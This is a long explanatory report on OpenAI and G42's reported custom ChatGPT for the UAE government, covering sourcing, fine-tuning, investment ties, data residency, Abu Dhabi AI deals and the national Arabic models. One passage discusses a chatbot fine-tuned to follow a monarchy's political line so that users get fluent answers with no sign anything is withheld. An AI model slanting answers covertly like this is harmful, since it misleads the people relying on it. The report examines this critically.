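# OpenAI and G42's custom ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

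## What did Semafor report in February 2026, and who is involved?

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 6 February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, on a custom version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies in the Gulf, with Abu Dhabi as its capital. The new version would use the local dialect of Arabic and might limit content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped its answers would follow the monarchy's political line.

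OpenAI already offered ChatGPT to the public in the UAE, and Semafor's story covered that service too. Some later coverage confused it with the government version. In this report, "the UAE version" means the fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government, and "global ChatGPT" means the public service, which remains available in the country subject to local law.

### The claims and their sources

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote the story, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026). He does not name his sources, which differ a good deal in weight, and he states no source for several claims.

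| Claim | Source in Albergotti's story |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and G42 are building a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions | "People familiar with the matter" |
| The fine-tuned version is for the government's use | OpenAI officials, speaking to Semafor |
| The UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One person who worked on the project |
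| It should be fluent in the local dialect and "may" carry content restrictions; details are still open | None stated |
| Global ChatGPT stays available, with changes where Emirati law prohibits content and a notice to the user | None stated; Albergotti presents it as OpenAI's plan |
| OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets, because the cost would be prohibitive | None stated |
| Small adjustments can draw out a dialect already present in the model's training text | A person familiar with the technique at OpenAI |

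OpenAI's officials confirmed only that a fine-tuned version exists as a project and that the government is the customer. "Government use" is vague, and could mean civil servants drafting letters or a chatbot on a ministry's website answering residents' questions. A political slant would matter far more in the second case, but Albergotti did not say which one OpenAI had in mind. The story also gives no launch date, ministry or name for the underlying model.

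Several people told Albergotti that the chatbot would accommodate the UAE's political outlook, which might mean little more than using the official names of places and offices. One person made a stronger claim, that the customer hoped the chatbot would take a line consistent with the monarchy's. Albergotti did not report whether OpenAI had agreed to this or refused, so the article does not show that OpenAI is building a chatbot to promote the Emirati monarchy.

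It is also unclear how far along the project was. Semafor's headline described OpenAI as "in talks" with G42, but its first sentence described the two companies as already working together. The news agency MT Newswires reported in its *Market Chatter* brief the following day that OpenAI had not immediately replied to its request for comment. OpenAI did publish a general statement on 6 February about localization, its word for adapting its models to a country's language, law and culture.

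### One hypothetical example and how it travelled

The best-known detail of the story is a hypothetical example about gay rights, and it concerns global ChatGPT. Albergotti reported that OpenAI planned to adapt that service to Emirati law and tell users when a restriction applied. To illustrate how such a notice could work, Albergotti wrote that if a country someday prohibited the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user there who asked about gay rights might see a message saying the request broke that country's law. Albergotti did not name a country in the example or report any decision about LGBTQ+ content in the UAE or anywhere else.

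Within hours, Sherwood News' *OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE* had applied the example to the tailored version instead of global ChatGPT. Its headline describes that version as one "that prohibits LGBTQ+ content", and its text includes a ban on discussing such content among the speech restrictions the version would follow. The article thus presented a hypothetical as a feature and changed a ban on promotion to a ban on discussion. It did not mention global ChatGPT or its notices.

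The mix-up matters because users who get a legal notice know that an answer exists but is withheld for legal reasons, while users of a model trained to follow a political line get a fluent answer and may have no sign that anything is missing. The only plan for notices that Albergotti reported was for global ChatGPT.

Other outlets made smaller changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) kept the two products apart and got the notices right. But it said the UAE version was "designed with content restrictions", while Albergotti had written only that it "may" come with them. It also turned a hope described by one person into "a key goal". eWeek called the partnership exclusive, apparently misreading the "Exclusive" label that Semafor had put on its scoop. These changes were avoidable. MT Newswires kept the products separate in four short paragraphs, and The Decoder's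 *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* preserved both the "may" and the single source for the political claim.

### How developers make and instruct a chatbot

Albergotti's technical claim, that OpenAI would tune an existing model and not train a new one, needs some background.

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training means adjusting the weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. After each wrong prediction, software adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with whatever the collection includes of a particular dialect or country's newspapers. After pre-training,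 the model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions.

Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers show it good answers, or reward it for answers that people or other programs rate highly. Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change the model's language, knowledge or behaviour. A developer who wanted a model to speak Emirati Arabic, the Gulf dialect that UAE nationals use in daily life, might fine-tune it on thousands of conversations in that dialect. A developer could also make a model favour a government's account of events by fine-tuning it on thousands of answers that do so. Either change is stored in the model's weights, where users cannot read it.

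Two other tools do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the operator gives the model before the user's first message, with standing instructions such as which language to use or which subjects to decline. The operator can rewrite it in minutes. A content filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks or alters some of them. A filter could produce the kind of legal notice Albergotti described for global ChatGPT, though he did not say what mechanism OpenAI would use.

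The person familiar with OpenAI's technique told Albergotti that subtle tweaks could make better use of dialect samples already in the pre-training data. On this account, the model has already been trained on some of the dialect, and post-training makes it use that dialect more readily. Albergotti also wrote that OpenAI "adds new layers" to its models. That phrase should probably be read loosely, because a layer in machine learning is a specific component of the network, and fine-tuning usually changes existing weights or trains a small set of extra ones beside them. OpenAI has not said which it does for the UAE.

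Albergotti saw two obstacles to making any such model comply with a country's rules. Models are nondeterministic: they can answer the same question differently each time, because software normally picks each next word partly at random from the likely ones. Users can also jailbreak a model by wording a request in a way that gets past its restrictions. A model will therefore follow a trained-in rule most of the time, but not always. Albergotti also argued that governments would find AI models much harder to control than social media, since people can run small open models on their own phones and dissidents can tune and share their own.

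That argument is about the public, so it applies mainly to global ChatGPT. An Emirati who dislikes a legal notice can use another chatbot. But a government that commissions a chatbot for its own offices or website chooses the model, and it keeps control of that chatbot even if people have freer ones on their phones.

### G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon

G42 was founded in 2018, according to the trade publication Verdict, and describes itself as a technology holding group. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a son of the UAE's founder and a brother of the country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed.

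Sheikh Tahnoon's other posts make G42 an unusual contractor. He is the UAE's national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) lists the businesses he oversees, which include First Abu Dhabi Bank, the conglomerate International Holding Company, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI and owns shares in OpenAI. Albergotti described MGX as backed by G42.

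MGX and G42 are linked by people as well as money. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired an MGX board meeting in October 2026 that Peng Xiao attended, according to a report by the state news agency WAM in the Dubai newspaper البيان (2026), *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»*. The board reviewed revenue growth at OpenAI and at its rival Anthropic, in which MGX also holds a stake. MGX had just taken part in a 65 billion dollar funding round for Anthropic, so OpenAI is not the only American laboratory that Abu Dhabi is funding.

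One man therefore holds a senior post in the government that would use the chatbot, chairs the company helping to build it, and chairs a fund that owns part of the company supplying the model. In an ordinary government software contract, these would be separate parties, and a disagreement between the customer and the contractor over the product's output might leave a record, but there is less reason to expect such a record here.

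The US government has also had worries about G42. According to Outlook India's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, a CIA operative surveilled G42 over its links to China and later advised Sheikh Tahnoon on what the company would have to do to win American trust. The two flew to Washington together in June 2024. American approval matters to G42 because advanced AI chips come from American companies and need export licences.

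### The partnership of October 2023

OpenAI and G42 had been partners for more than two years when Albergotti's story came out. G42 (2023) announced the partnership from Dubai on 18 October 2023. It would build products on OpenAI's models for organisations in the UAE and the wider region, in fields where it already worked: financial services, energy, healthcare and public services. It would also give OpenAI priority on its computing capacity so that the models could run locally in Microsoft Azure data centres. Verdict noted that the companies did not disclose financial terms.

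The partnership included public services from the start, so a government chatbot was a small step. In G42's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of solutions that "resonate with the nuances of the region". In 2023, OpenAI supplied the model and G42 integrated it into customers' systems without changing it. The work described in Albergotti's story goes further, because fine-tuning changes the model.

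In December 2023, AGBI's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 for up to $10bn funding* (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had discussed raising 8 to 10 billion dollars from G42 for a new chip venture. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced a firmer plan called Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure in the United States.

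### Emirati money in OpenAI

MGX was among the buyers in an October 2025 share sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to a group that also included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025). Because this was a secondary sale, the money went to the employees and not to OpenAI. A month earlier, Abu Dhabi's AI university had given Altman its first honorary doctorate.

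When Albergotti's story appeared, Altman was seeking another 50 billion dollars, and Albergotti thought Emirati capital might again be crucial. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round in which investors committed 122 billion dollars to the company, at a valuation of 852 billion. It named the Emirati firm MGX as one of those that had led the round with SoftBank, but did not say how much MGX had committed.

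By October, OpenAI was raising money again. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported that OpenAI was asking UAE funds and the American asset manager BlackRock to join a $30 billion round at a valuation it had set itself. That valuation was $1.4 trillion before the new money, and a consortium of UAE funds might invest up to $10 billion, according to people cited secondhand by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) in *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资*.

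Investors seem to have baulked, and by 6 November OpenAI had cut the round to at most 20 billion dollars, at a valuation of 1.25 trillion. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, relayed a report that a group of UAE investors including MGX had promised several billion dollars and would probably be the largest backer. Altman had signed agreements on energy and government work in Abu Dhabi four days earlier, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) linked them to the fundraising in its headline.

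None of this gives Abu Dhabi control of OpenAI. Ten billion dollars at the October price would have bought about 0.7 per cent of the company. If the money brings influence, it is because OpenAI keeps needing more, and a company that has just had to shrink a funding round has a reason to keep its biggest investor content. This is an inference from the incentives, as neither Albergotti nor the reporters who followed the funding rounds described any condition about how ChatGPT should behave.

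OpenAI received the first $11 billion of the smaller round on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, and up to $9 billion more could follow. Those sources did not name the backers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so the Emirati share of that first payment is unknown.

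## Has the UAE version been released, and what does the government use now?

The UAE version has not been released, as far as the public record shows. Searches of English and Arabic news up to early December 2026 found no launch, pilot or product name, and no official mention of it after OpenAI's officials spoke to Albergotti in February. This lack of news is weaker evidence than it would be for a consumer product, because a ministry can start using an internal chatbot without telling anyone. The project could equally have stalled or turned into something else.

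Arabic news sites report a "custom version" of ChatGPT that is unrelated to the government project. In August 2026, الإمارات اليوم's *للمراهقين بين 13 و17 عاماً.. "أوبن إيه آي" تطلق نسخة مخصصة* (2026) used the phrase for a version aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds, which switches on automatically when OpenAI's software estimates that a user is under 18.

In other deals with Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has sold its models to state bodies and arranged for the models to run on computers inside the country. The parties announced these deals without mentioning Emirati Arabic, speech restrictions or a specially tuned model, so there is no basis for calling any of these products the UAE version.

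### Where the data and the computing stay

When a civil servant asks ChatGPT to summarise a file, the file goes to OpenAI's servers, and a government may not want that file to leave the country. Requirements to keep data in the country are spreading across the UAE's government, healthcare and financial sectors, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

OpenAI offers customers two guarantees, data residency and inference residency. Data residency means that conversations, uploaded files and other saved content are stored in the country or region the customer has chosen. Inference residency means that inference, the computing a trained model does to produce an answer, also happens there, on chips called GPUs.

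OpenAI began with data storage, adding the UAE to its list of storage locations in a 27 October 2025 update to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). It offered this to new workspaces on ChatGPT's enterprise and education plans, and to some customers of the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. Cabral (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users* that OpenAI publicised the service in the UAE on 25 November.

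Customers' data would be stored in Microsoft's Azure data centres in the UAE, and by default OpenAI would not train its models on it. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* listed G42, the state investor Mubadala and four universities among the organisations already using OpenAI's technology, but no ministry. The guarantee applied only to stored data, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*, so a GPU in another country could still process an Emirati customer's prompt.

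In August 2026, the UAE became the third place where OpenAI offered inference residency, after the United States and Europe (Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*). At the end of that month, OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only one model available with it, GPT-5.2, although the company already had a newer GPT-5.6 family. Customers using it also initially went without image generation, improved memory and a product called ChatGPT Work. They could search the web, but not OpenAI's offline index.

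OpenAI quickly eased the restrictions. By October it was offering GPT-5.5 and a GPT-5.6 model called Luna. By late November it had opened the GPT-5.6 family to these customers and no longer listed image generation or ChatGPT Work as missing. Improved memory, the offline index and ChatGPT's workspace agents were still unavailable.

Even a customer with both guarantees cannot keep everything in the UAE. OpenAI promises only that GPU computing on the customer's content will stay there. Logins, analytics, request routing and text extraction from uploaded PDF or Word files may run abroad, so a ministry's confidential document might be processed on a foreign computer before its text reaches the model in the UAE. If a user searches the web or connects an outside app, the data sent to that provider falls under the provider's own terms.

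Both guarantees are about location. Running a model in an Emirati data centre does not change its weights, so neither guarantee means the government has a chatbot with a local dialect or a political line. The models OpenAI lists for the UAE on its public help page all come from its general range, though a model made for a single customer might well not be listed there.

### The February agreement with Inception

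On 10 February 2026, four days after Albergotti's story, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a large agreement to develop AI tools with G42's subsidiary Inception. The agreement is part of the emirate's plan to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. The department did not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT, or say which models the tools would use.

The tools are for back-office work. In procurement, they would register suppliers, handle repeat orders, draft requests for proposals and help officials negotiate. In human resources, they would match Emiratis to jobs through Mawaheb, the government's talent platform, and refine the matches using data on who was hired and who stayed. The department said it had identified more than 200 uses of AI across government, with over 100 already running. It expected the procurement tools to add about 25 uses and the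 human resources tools at least 10.

These tools serve the government of Abu Dhabi, the emirate the department belongs to, whereas Albergotti wrote that the UAE version was for the country's federal government. The same family leads both governments, and a product could easily pass from one to the other, but an agreement with the emirate does not show what federal ministries use.

### The four agreements of November 2026

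OpenAI was openly a party to the next round of agreements. On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who then watched the signing of the four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carried the state news agency's account of them.

| Parties | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI | Turn selected policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can use, to help officials check applications |
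| ADNOC (the state oil company), G42's subsidiary Inception42, and OpenAI | Use OpenAI's GPT models across ADNOC's operations, with the computing done in the UAE |
| Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI | Analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks |
| Inception42 and OpenAI | Promote the use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education for five years |

G42 is involved in three of the four through Inception42. Gulf News does not explain how Inception42 relates to the Inception that signed in February.

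The ADNOC agreement gives some idea of how G42 adapts OpenAI's models for a customer. The multi-year deal covers an OpenAI platform for coordinating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, according to MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026). Inception42's role is to connect the models to ADNOC's data (نوفل, *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»*, 2026). In systems of this kind, software usually finds the relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer questions about the company without any change to its weights.

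If a UAE version is still coming, it seems most likely to come under the five-year agreement, which covers government and commits OpenAI and Inception42 to building products together for large Emirati organisations. OpenAI will contribute engineers as well as models. But this is a guess based on how the two companies divide the work. The official account describes general AI adoption and consultancy, which could fill the full five years without anyone fine-tuning a model for the UAE.

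### How the food-import pilot works

The agreement with the Abu Dhabi government is the only one of the four with a documented use inside a public authority. The Department of Government Enablement runs it under the name Machine-Readable Government. Its first pilot is operating at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, where it deals with food imports.

The official description is short, so here is an invented example. Suppose a regulation requires every shipment of frozen chicken to have a health certificate from the exporting country and a label in Arabic.

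1. The government converts the rule into machine-readable form. A regulation is ordinary prose and may pack several requirements and exceptions into a paragraph. The converted version might list the certificate and the label as separate conditions, say which products they apply to, and record the clause each one came from. Abu Dhabi has not published its format, which could be program code or structured text.
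2. An importer applies, and the AI system checks the application against the converted rules. In the example, it would look for a valid certificate and an Arabic label. The model runs on GPUs in the UAE under OpenAI's inference residency.
3. The system links its assessment to the rule behind it. If the certificate were missing, the official would see that finding together with the clause that requires one.
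4. An official decides whether to approve the application, and remains accountable for the decision.

The third step is the most useful safeguard, because an official who doubts a finding can look up the rule. It helps less when the mistake happened in the first step. If the person or program converting the regulation left out an exemption for small shipments, the system would wrongly flag every small shipment and cite a real clause each time. An official would notice only by checking the original wording.

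How often officials do that will depend on how much time they have. Abu Dhabi expects the system to cut processing from days to minutes (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). Some of that saving presumably comes from officials no longer reading each file closely, which makes them less likely to catch errors. The official announcement included no error rate or count of applications processed, so it is hard to tell how well the pilot works.

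The rollout is also small. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) contrasted the emirate's ambitions with the single pilot it had launched, with no word on how many services would follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, likewise found that only the food-import service was running.

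This pilot is probably either separate from the project Albergotti's sources described or one part of a wider plan that nobody has described in public. The timing fits, since a senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid that the partnership began early in 2026, but little else matches. Albergotti described a chatbot fluent in the local dialect, with a possible political slant, and neither feature has much bearing on whether a shipment of chicken has the right certificate.

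### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, OpenAI's largest project in the country, is not yet ready to run ChatGPT. The one-gigawatt cluster is expected to cost $30 billion and is the first phase of a five-gigawatt site called the UAE-US AI Campus. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models.

The opening of the first 200 megawatts has been delayed. In December 2025, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026, the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)).

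By then the site had also become a possible military target. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

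Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus because of Iranian attacks (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase would go ahead with extra protection. Later phases would probably be spread across several sites in the country, some underground, and officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress".

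On 8 December 2026 Khazna, the G42 company building the site, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The site was entering commissioning, the testing stage before a data centre opens, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The 200 megawatts is a measure of computing capacity. Data centres use electricity, so the headline of *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) is mistaken in describing the buildings as generating 200 megawatts.

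The GPUs that have run ChatGPT inside the UAE since August are almost certainly not at Stargate UAE. tbreak wrote that month that Stargate UAE was starting to come online, which now looks premature. OpenAI has not identified the data centres it uses for inference residency.

### Nationwide ChatGPT and the free Plus story

In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the first deal in its OpenAI for Countries programme, and said the UAE would be "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide". People there could already use ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not explain what would change.

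News sites soon reported this as a promise of free ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription, for every resident. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Plus nor free access. The story may have come from a more modest claim in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, which attributed to OpenAI a statement that "an enhanced version of ChatGPT" would be free nationwide. An OpenAI spokesperson could have told reporters something similar, and readers could easily have taken "enhanced" to mean Plus. There is no sign that OpenAI ever launched a free nationwide upgrade.

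OpenAI said ChatGPT's user base in the UAE had tripled in a year, according to Middle East AI News, with especially strong use among people aged 18 to 34. The company offers data residency at no extra cost, but only to organisations that already pay for its enterprise or education plans.

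## Why does the UAE want ChatGPT when it builds its own Arabic models?

On the Arabist blog, the writer Issandr Amrani linked to Albergotti's story and asked why the UAE was not relying on the models it had developed locally, "even if they are not as advanced."

Abu Dhabi has backed three families of language models since 2023, and G42, OpenAI's partner on the UAE version of ChatGPT, helped make two of them. The UAE could train one of these models to use its dialect and reflect its politics without involving OpenAI. Neither G42 nor OpenAI seems to have answered Amrani publicly, so any answer has to be inferred from what the models can do, what they cost and who controls them.

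### The national models

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. All three Emirati families include open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and fine-tune it.

| Family | Makers | Main releases |
|---|---|---|
| Jais | G42's subsidiary Inception, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip company Cerebras | First model in August 2023; Jais 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, in December 2025 |
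| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi | Falcon 180B in September 2023; an Arabic version with 7 billion parameters in May 2025, and Arabic versions with up to 34 billion in January 2026 |
| K2 | MBZUAI, with G42 and Cerebras on K2 Think | K2 Think in September 2025; K2 Think V2, with 70 billion parameters, in January 2026; K2 Horizon, with up to 375 billion, in September 2026 |

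Jais, the model built around Arabic, was also G42's first answer to ChatGPT. In May 2024 another G42 subsidiary, Core42, launched Jais Chat, a public chatbot that worked in Arabic and English and looked much like ChatGPT. Geo News (2024) reported that Core42 planned to add document processing, voice conversations and subscriptions for businesses. The plans it reported did not include a version for ministries. G42 therefore had its own Arabic chatbot almost two years before Albergotti's story, although it was already selling OpenAI's models as well.

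MBZUAI designed the K2 family, which is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2, for reasoning and, later, for tasks that take many steps. The university calls K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", a distinction that matters because the first K2 Think was built on Qwen2.5, a model whose training data its Chinese developer, Alibaba, has not published. AAP's *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*, a September 2025 press release, nevertheless described that first version as fully open source, from its training data to its code. MBZUAI (2026) later described V2 as the first version to be open from end to end. V2 uses the university's own base model, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes as built from scratch. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside listing, links to V2's data, weights and training code.

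MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon on 3 September as six models, the smallest meant to run on a watch. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, in which software sends each word through only a few of the network's many parts. It stores 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion at a time, so it needs much less computation to run. Only the largest model's final weights were available at first, with its data and training code promised for later, according to its Hugging Face download page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, although the launch announcement said that everything was open. By November MBZUAI had released most of what it had announced. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI publishes nothing comparable for the models behind ChatGPT.

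### How they compare with OpenAI's models

Amrani's phrase "not as advanced" understated the gap in February. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which K2 Horizon scored 47 at launch. That was 30 points more than its predecessor, according to the company's post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The predecessor, presumably K2 Think V2, therefore scored about 17. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had scored 59 (Sol), 55 (Terra) and 51 (Luna), according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

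So when OpenAI and G42 were discussing the UAE version, the best MBZUAI model was nowhere near ChatGPT. Seven months later its successor was four points behind Luna. (In Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, the score is 31. The drop almost certainly comes from the new version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October.)

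OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 is a useful comparison because OpenAI runs it on computers inside the UAE. MBZUAI tested K2 Horizon against Luna and Terra, though not against Sol. These are some of the results in *K2-Horizon*:

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step tasks with software tools (Toolathlon-Verified) | 65.3 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
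| Customer service for a bank (τ³-Banking) | 34.0 | 31.1 | 28.7 |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| Factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience accuracy) | 23.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| Avoiding wrong answers when unsure (AA-Omniscience non-hallucination) | 74.7 | 7.4 | 10.2 |

K2 Horizon is about level with these two models at office-style tasks and well behind them in knowledge. The surprising last row shows how often each model held back instead of giving a wrong answer, as a share of the questions it failed to get right. MBZUAI trained K2 Horizon to abstain when unsure. A ministry might value that more than a few extra points elsewhere, because an official can look up a fact the model leaves out but may never notice that one is invented.

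These are essentially English-language tests, so they show little about how well any of the models would write a letter in Arabic, let alone in the Emirati dialect. K2 Horizon also accepts only text, so a ministry using it would need a separate program to handle a scanned health certificate. ChatGPT can read photographs and scans. It also comes with search, file handling and an interface that many civil servants probably know from home, none of which is included with downloadable weights.

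### Why most states cannot train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and the companies that make them spend more on AI than most governments could. In early 2025, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were expected to spend more than $300 billion between them on AI that year. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly raised $6 billion to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

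A rough calculation shows what a cluster of that size means. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The largest K2 Horizon model used 23.6 billion parameters on each of 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training:

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, xAI's 100,000 chips could do that much arithmetic in about 15 hours. This estimate excludes experiments, failed runs and the generation of roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text by MBZUAI for the family. Still, a company with such a cluster can devote months of computing to one model and try many ideas that do not work.

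The cost also recurs, because a state that had matched the best models in spring 2026 would have fallen behind by the summer. Artificial Analysis reported that four companies released frontier models within eight days in July, and that the number of laboratories with a model above 50 on the index had risen from two in early June to six.

Cost is enough to explain why most states don't build frontier models, but the UAE has the money. MGX alone is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The UAE has lacked researchers and chips. MBZUAI's model-building institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, and it trained K2 Horizon on American chips, Nvidia H200s. Abu Dhabi's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic give it a share in frontier models that it did not have to build.

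### Building, adapting or buying

A government that wants its own chatbot can train a model from scratch, adapt an existing open model, or have the owner of a closed model tune it. The UAE's custom ChatGPT takes the third approach.

| | Train its own model | Adapt an open model | Have a closed model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high, and again for each generation | Fine-tuning, computing and staff | The supplier's fees; no price is public for the UAE version |
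| Ability | Close to OpenAI's cheaper models on some tasks, in the UAE's case | Near the frontier with the best Chinese models | Whatever the supplier sells, including frontier models |
| Control over updates | Full | The government can keep its copy, but needs the developer for new versions | The supplier decides when to replace a model |
| Exposure to US export rules | New chips | New chips | New chips if the model runs at home, and the supplier's freedom to provide it |
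| If the supplier withdraws | The model still works | The existing copy still works | The chatbot may stop |

Adapting an open model looks like the best bargain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that three open models performed nearly as well as the leading closed ones at between one-sixth and half of the price. A small adapted model can also do well in Arabic. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models with 150 questions on grammar, spelling and comprehension. ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model made by further training an existing model, got 74 per cent right, while Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5, with twice as many parameters, got 61 per cent. Inception used the same approach to make a version of Jais from Meta's open model Llama 2.

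The three models in the April comparison are Chinese, which is a difficulty for the UAE. Emirati officials have told Washington that they are separating their AI industry from China's, and one told CSIS, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." G42 says it sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. CSIS was not entirely convinced, because the stakes reportedly went to another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. Even so, a federal chatbot running openly on a Chinese model would be awkward while the UAE needs American licences for its chips.

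This problem remains even when the UAE trains a model at home. K2 Horizon, the country's most independent large model, runs on American chips. MBZUAI made the model's fine-tuning data mainly with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, according to *K2-Horizon*.

Having OpenAI tune ChatGPT avoids the Chinese connection and gives the UAE a stronger model but less control. When OpenAI replaces the tuned model, someone has to repeat the work on the new one and check that the dialect and any restrictions still hold. OpenAI keeps the weights, so the government cannot stay on the old version unless its contract allows that. The American government also has some influence, since OpenAI says it coordinates its programme for foreign governments with Washington. A dispute with OpenAI or Washington could leave ministries without their chatbot.

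The national models partly protect the UAE against that. The weights of the largest K2 Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, so they fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory on a server with eight H200s. If OpenAI left and the United States stopped exporting chips, a ministry that already had one such server could keep running K2 Horizon, though not for many people at once. This fallback is much better than it was in February, and it should also help the UAE when it negotiates with OpenAI.

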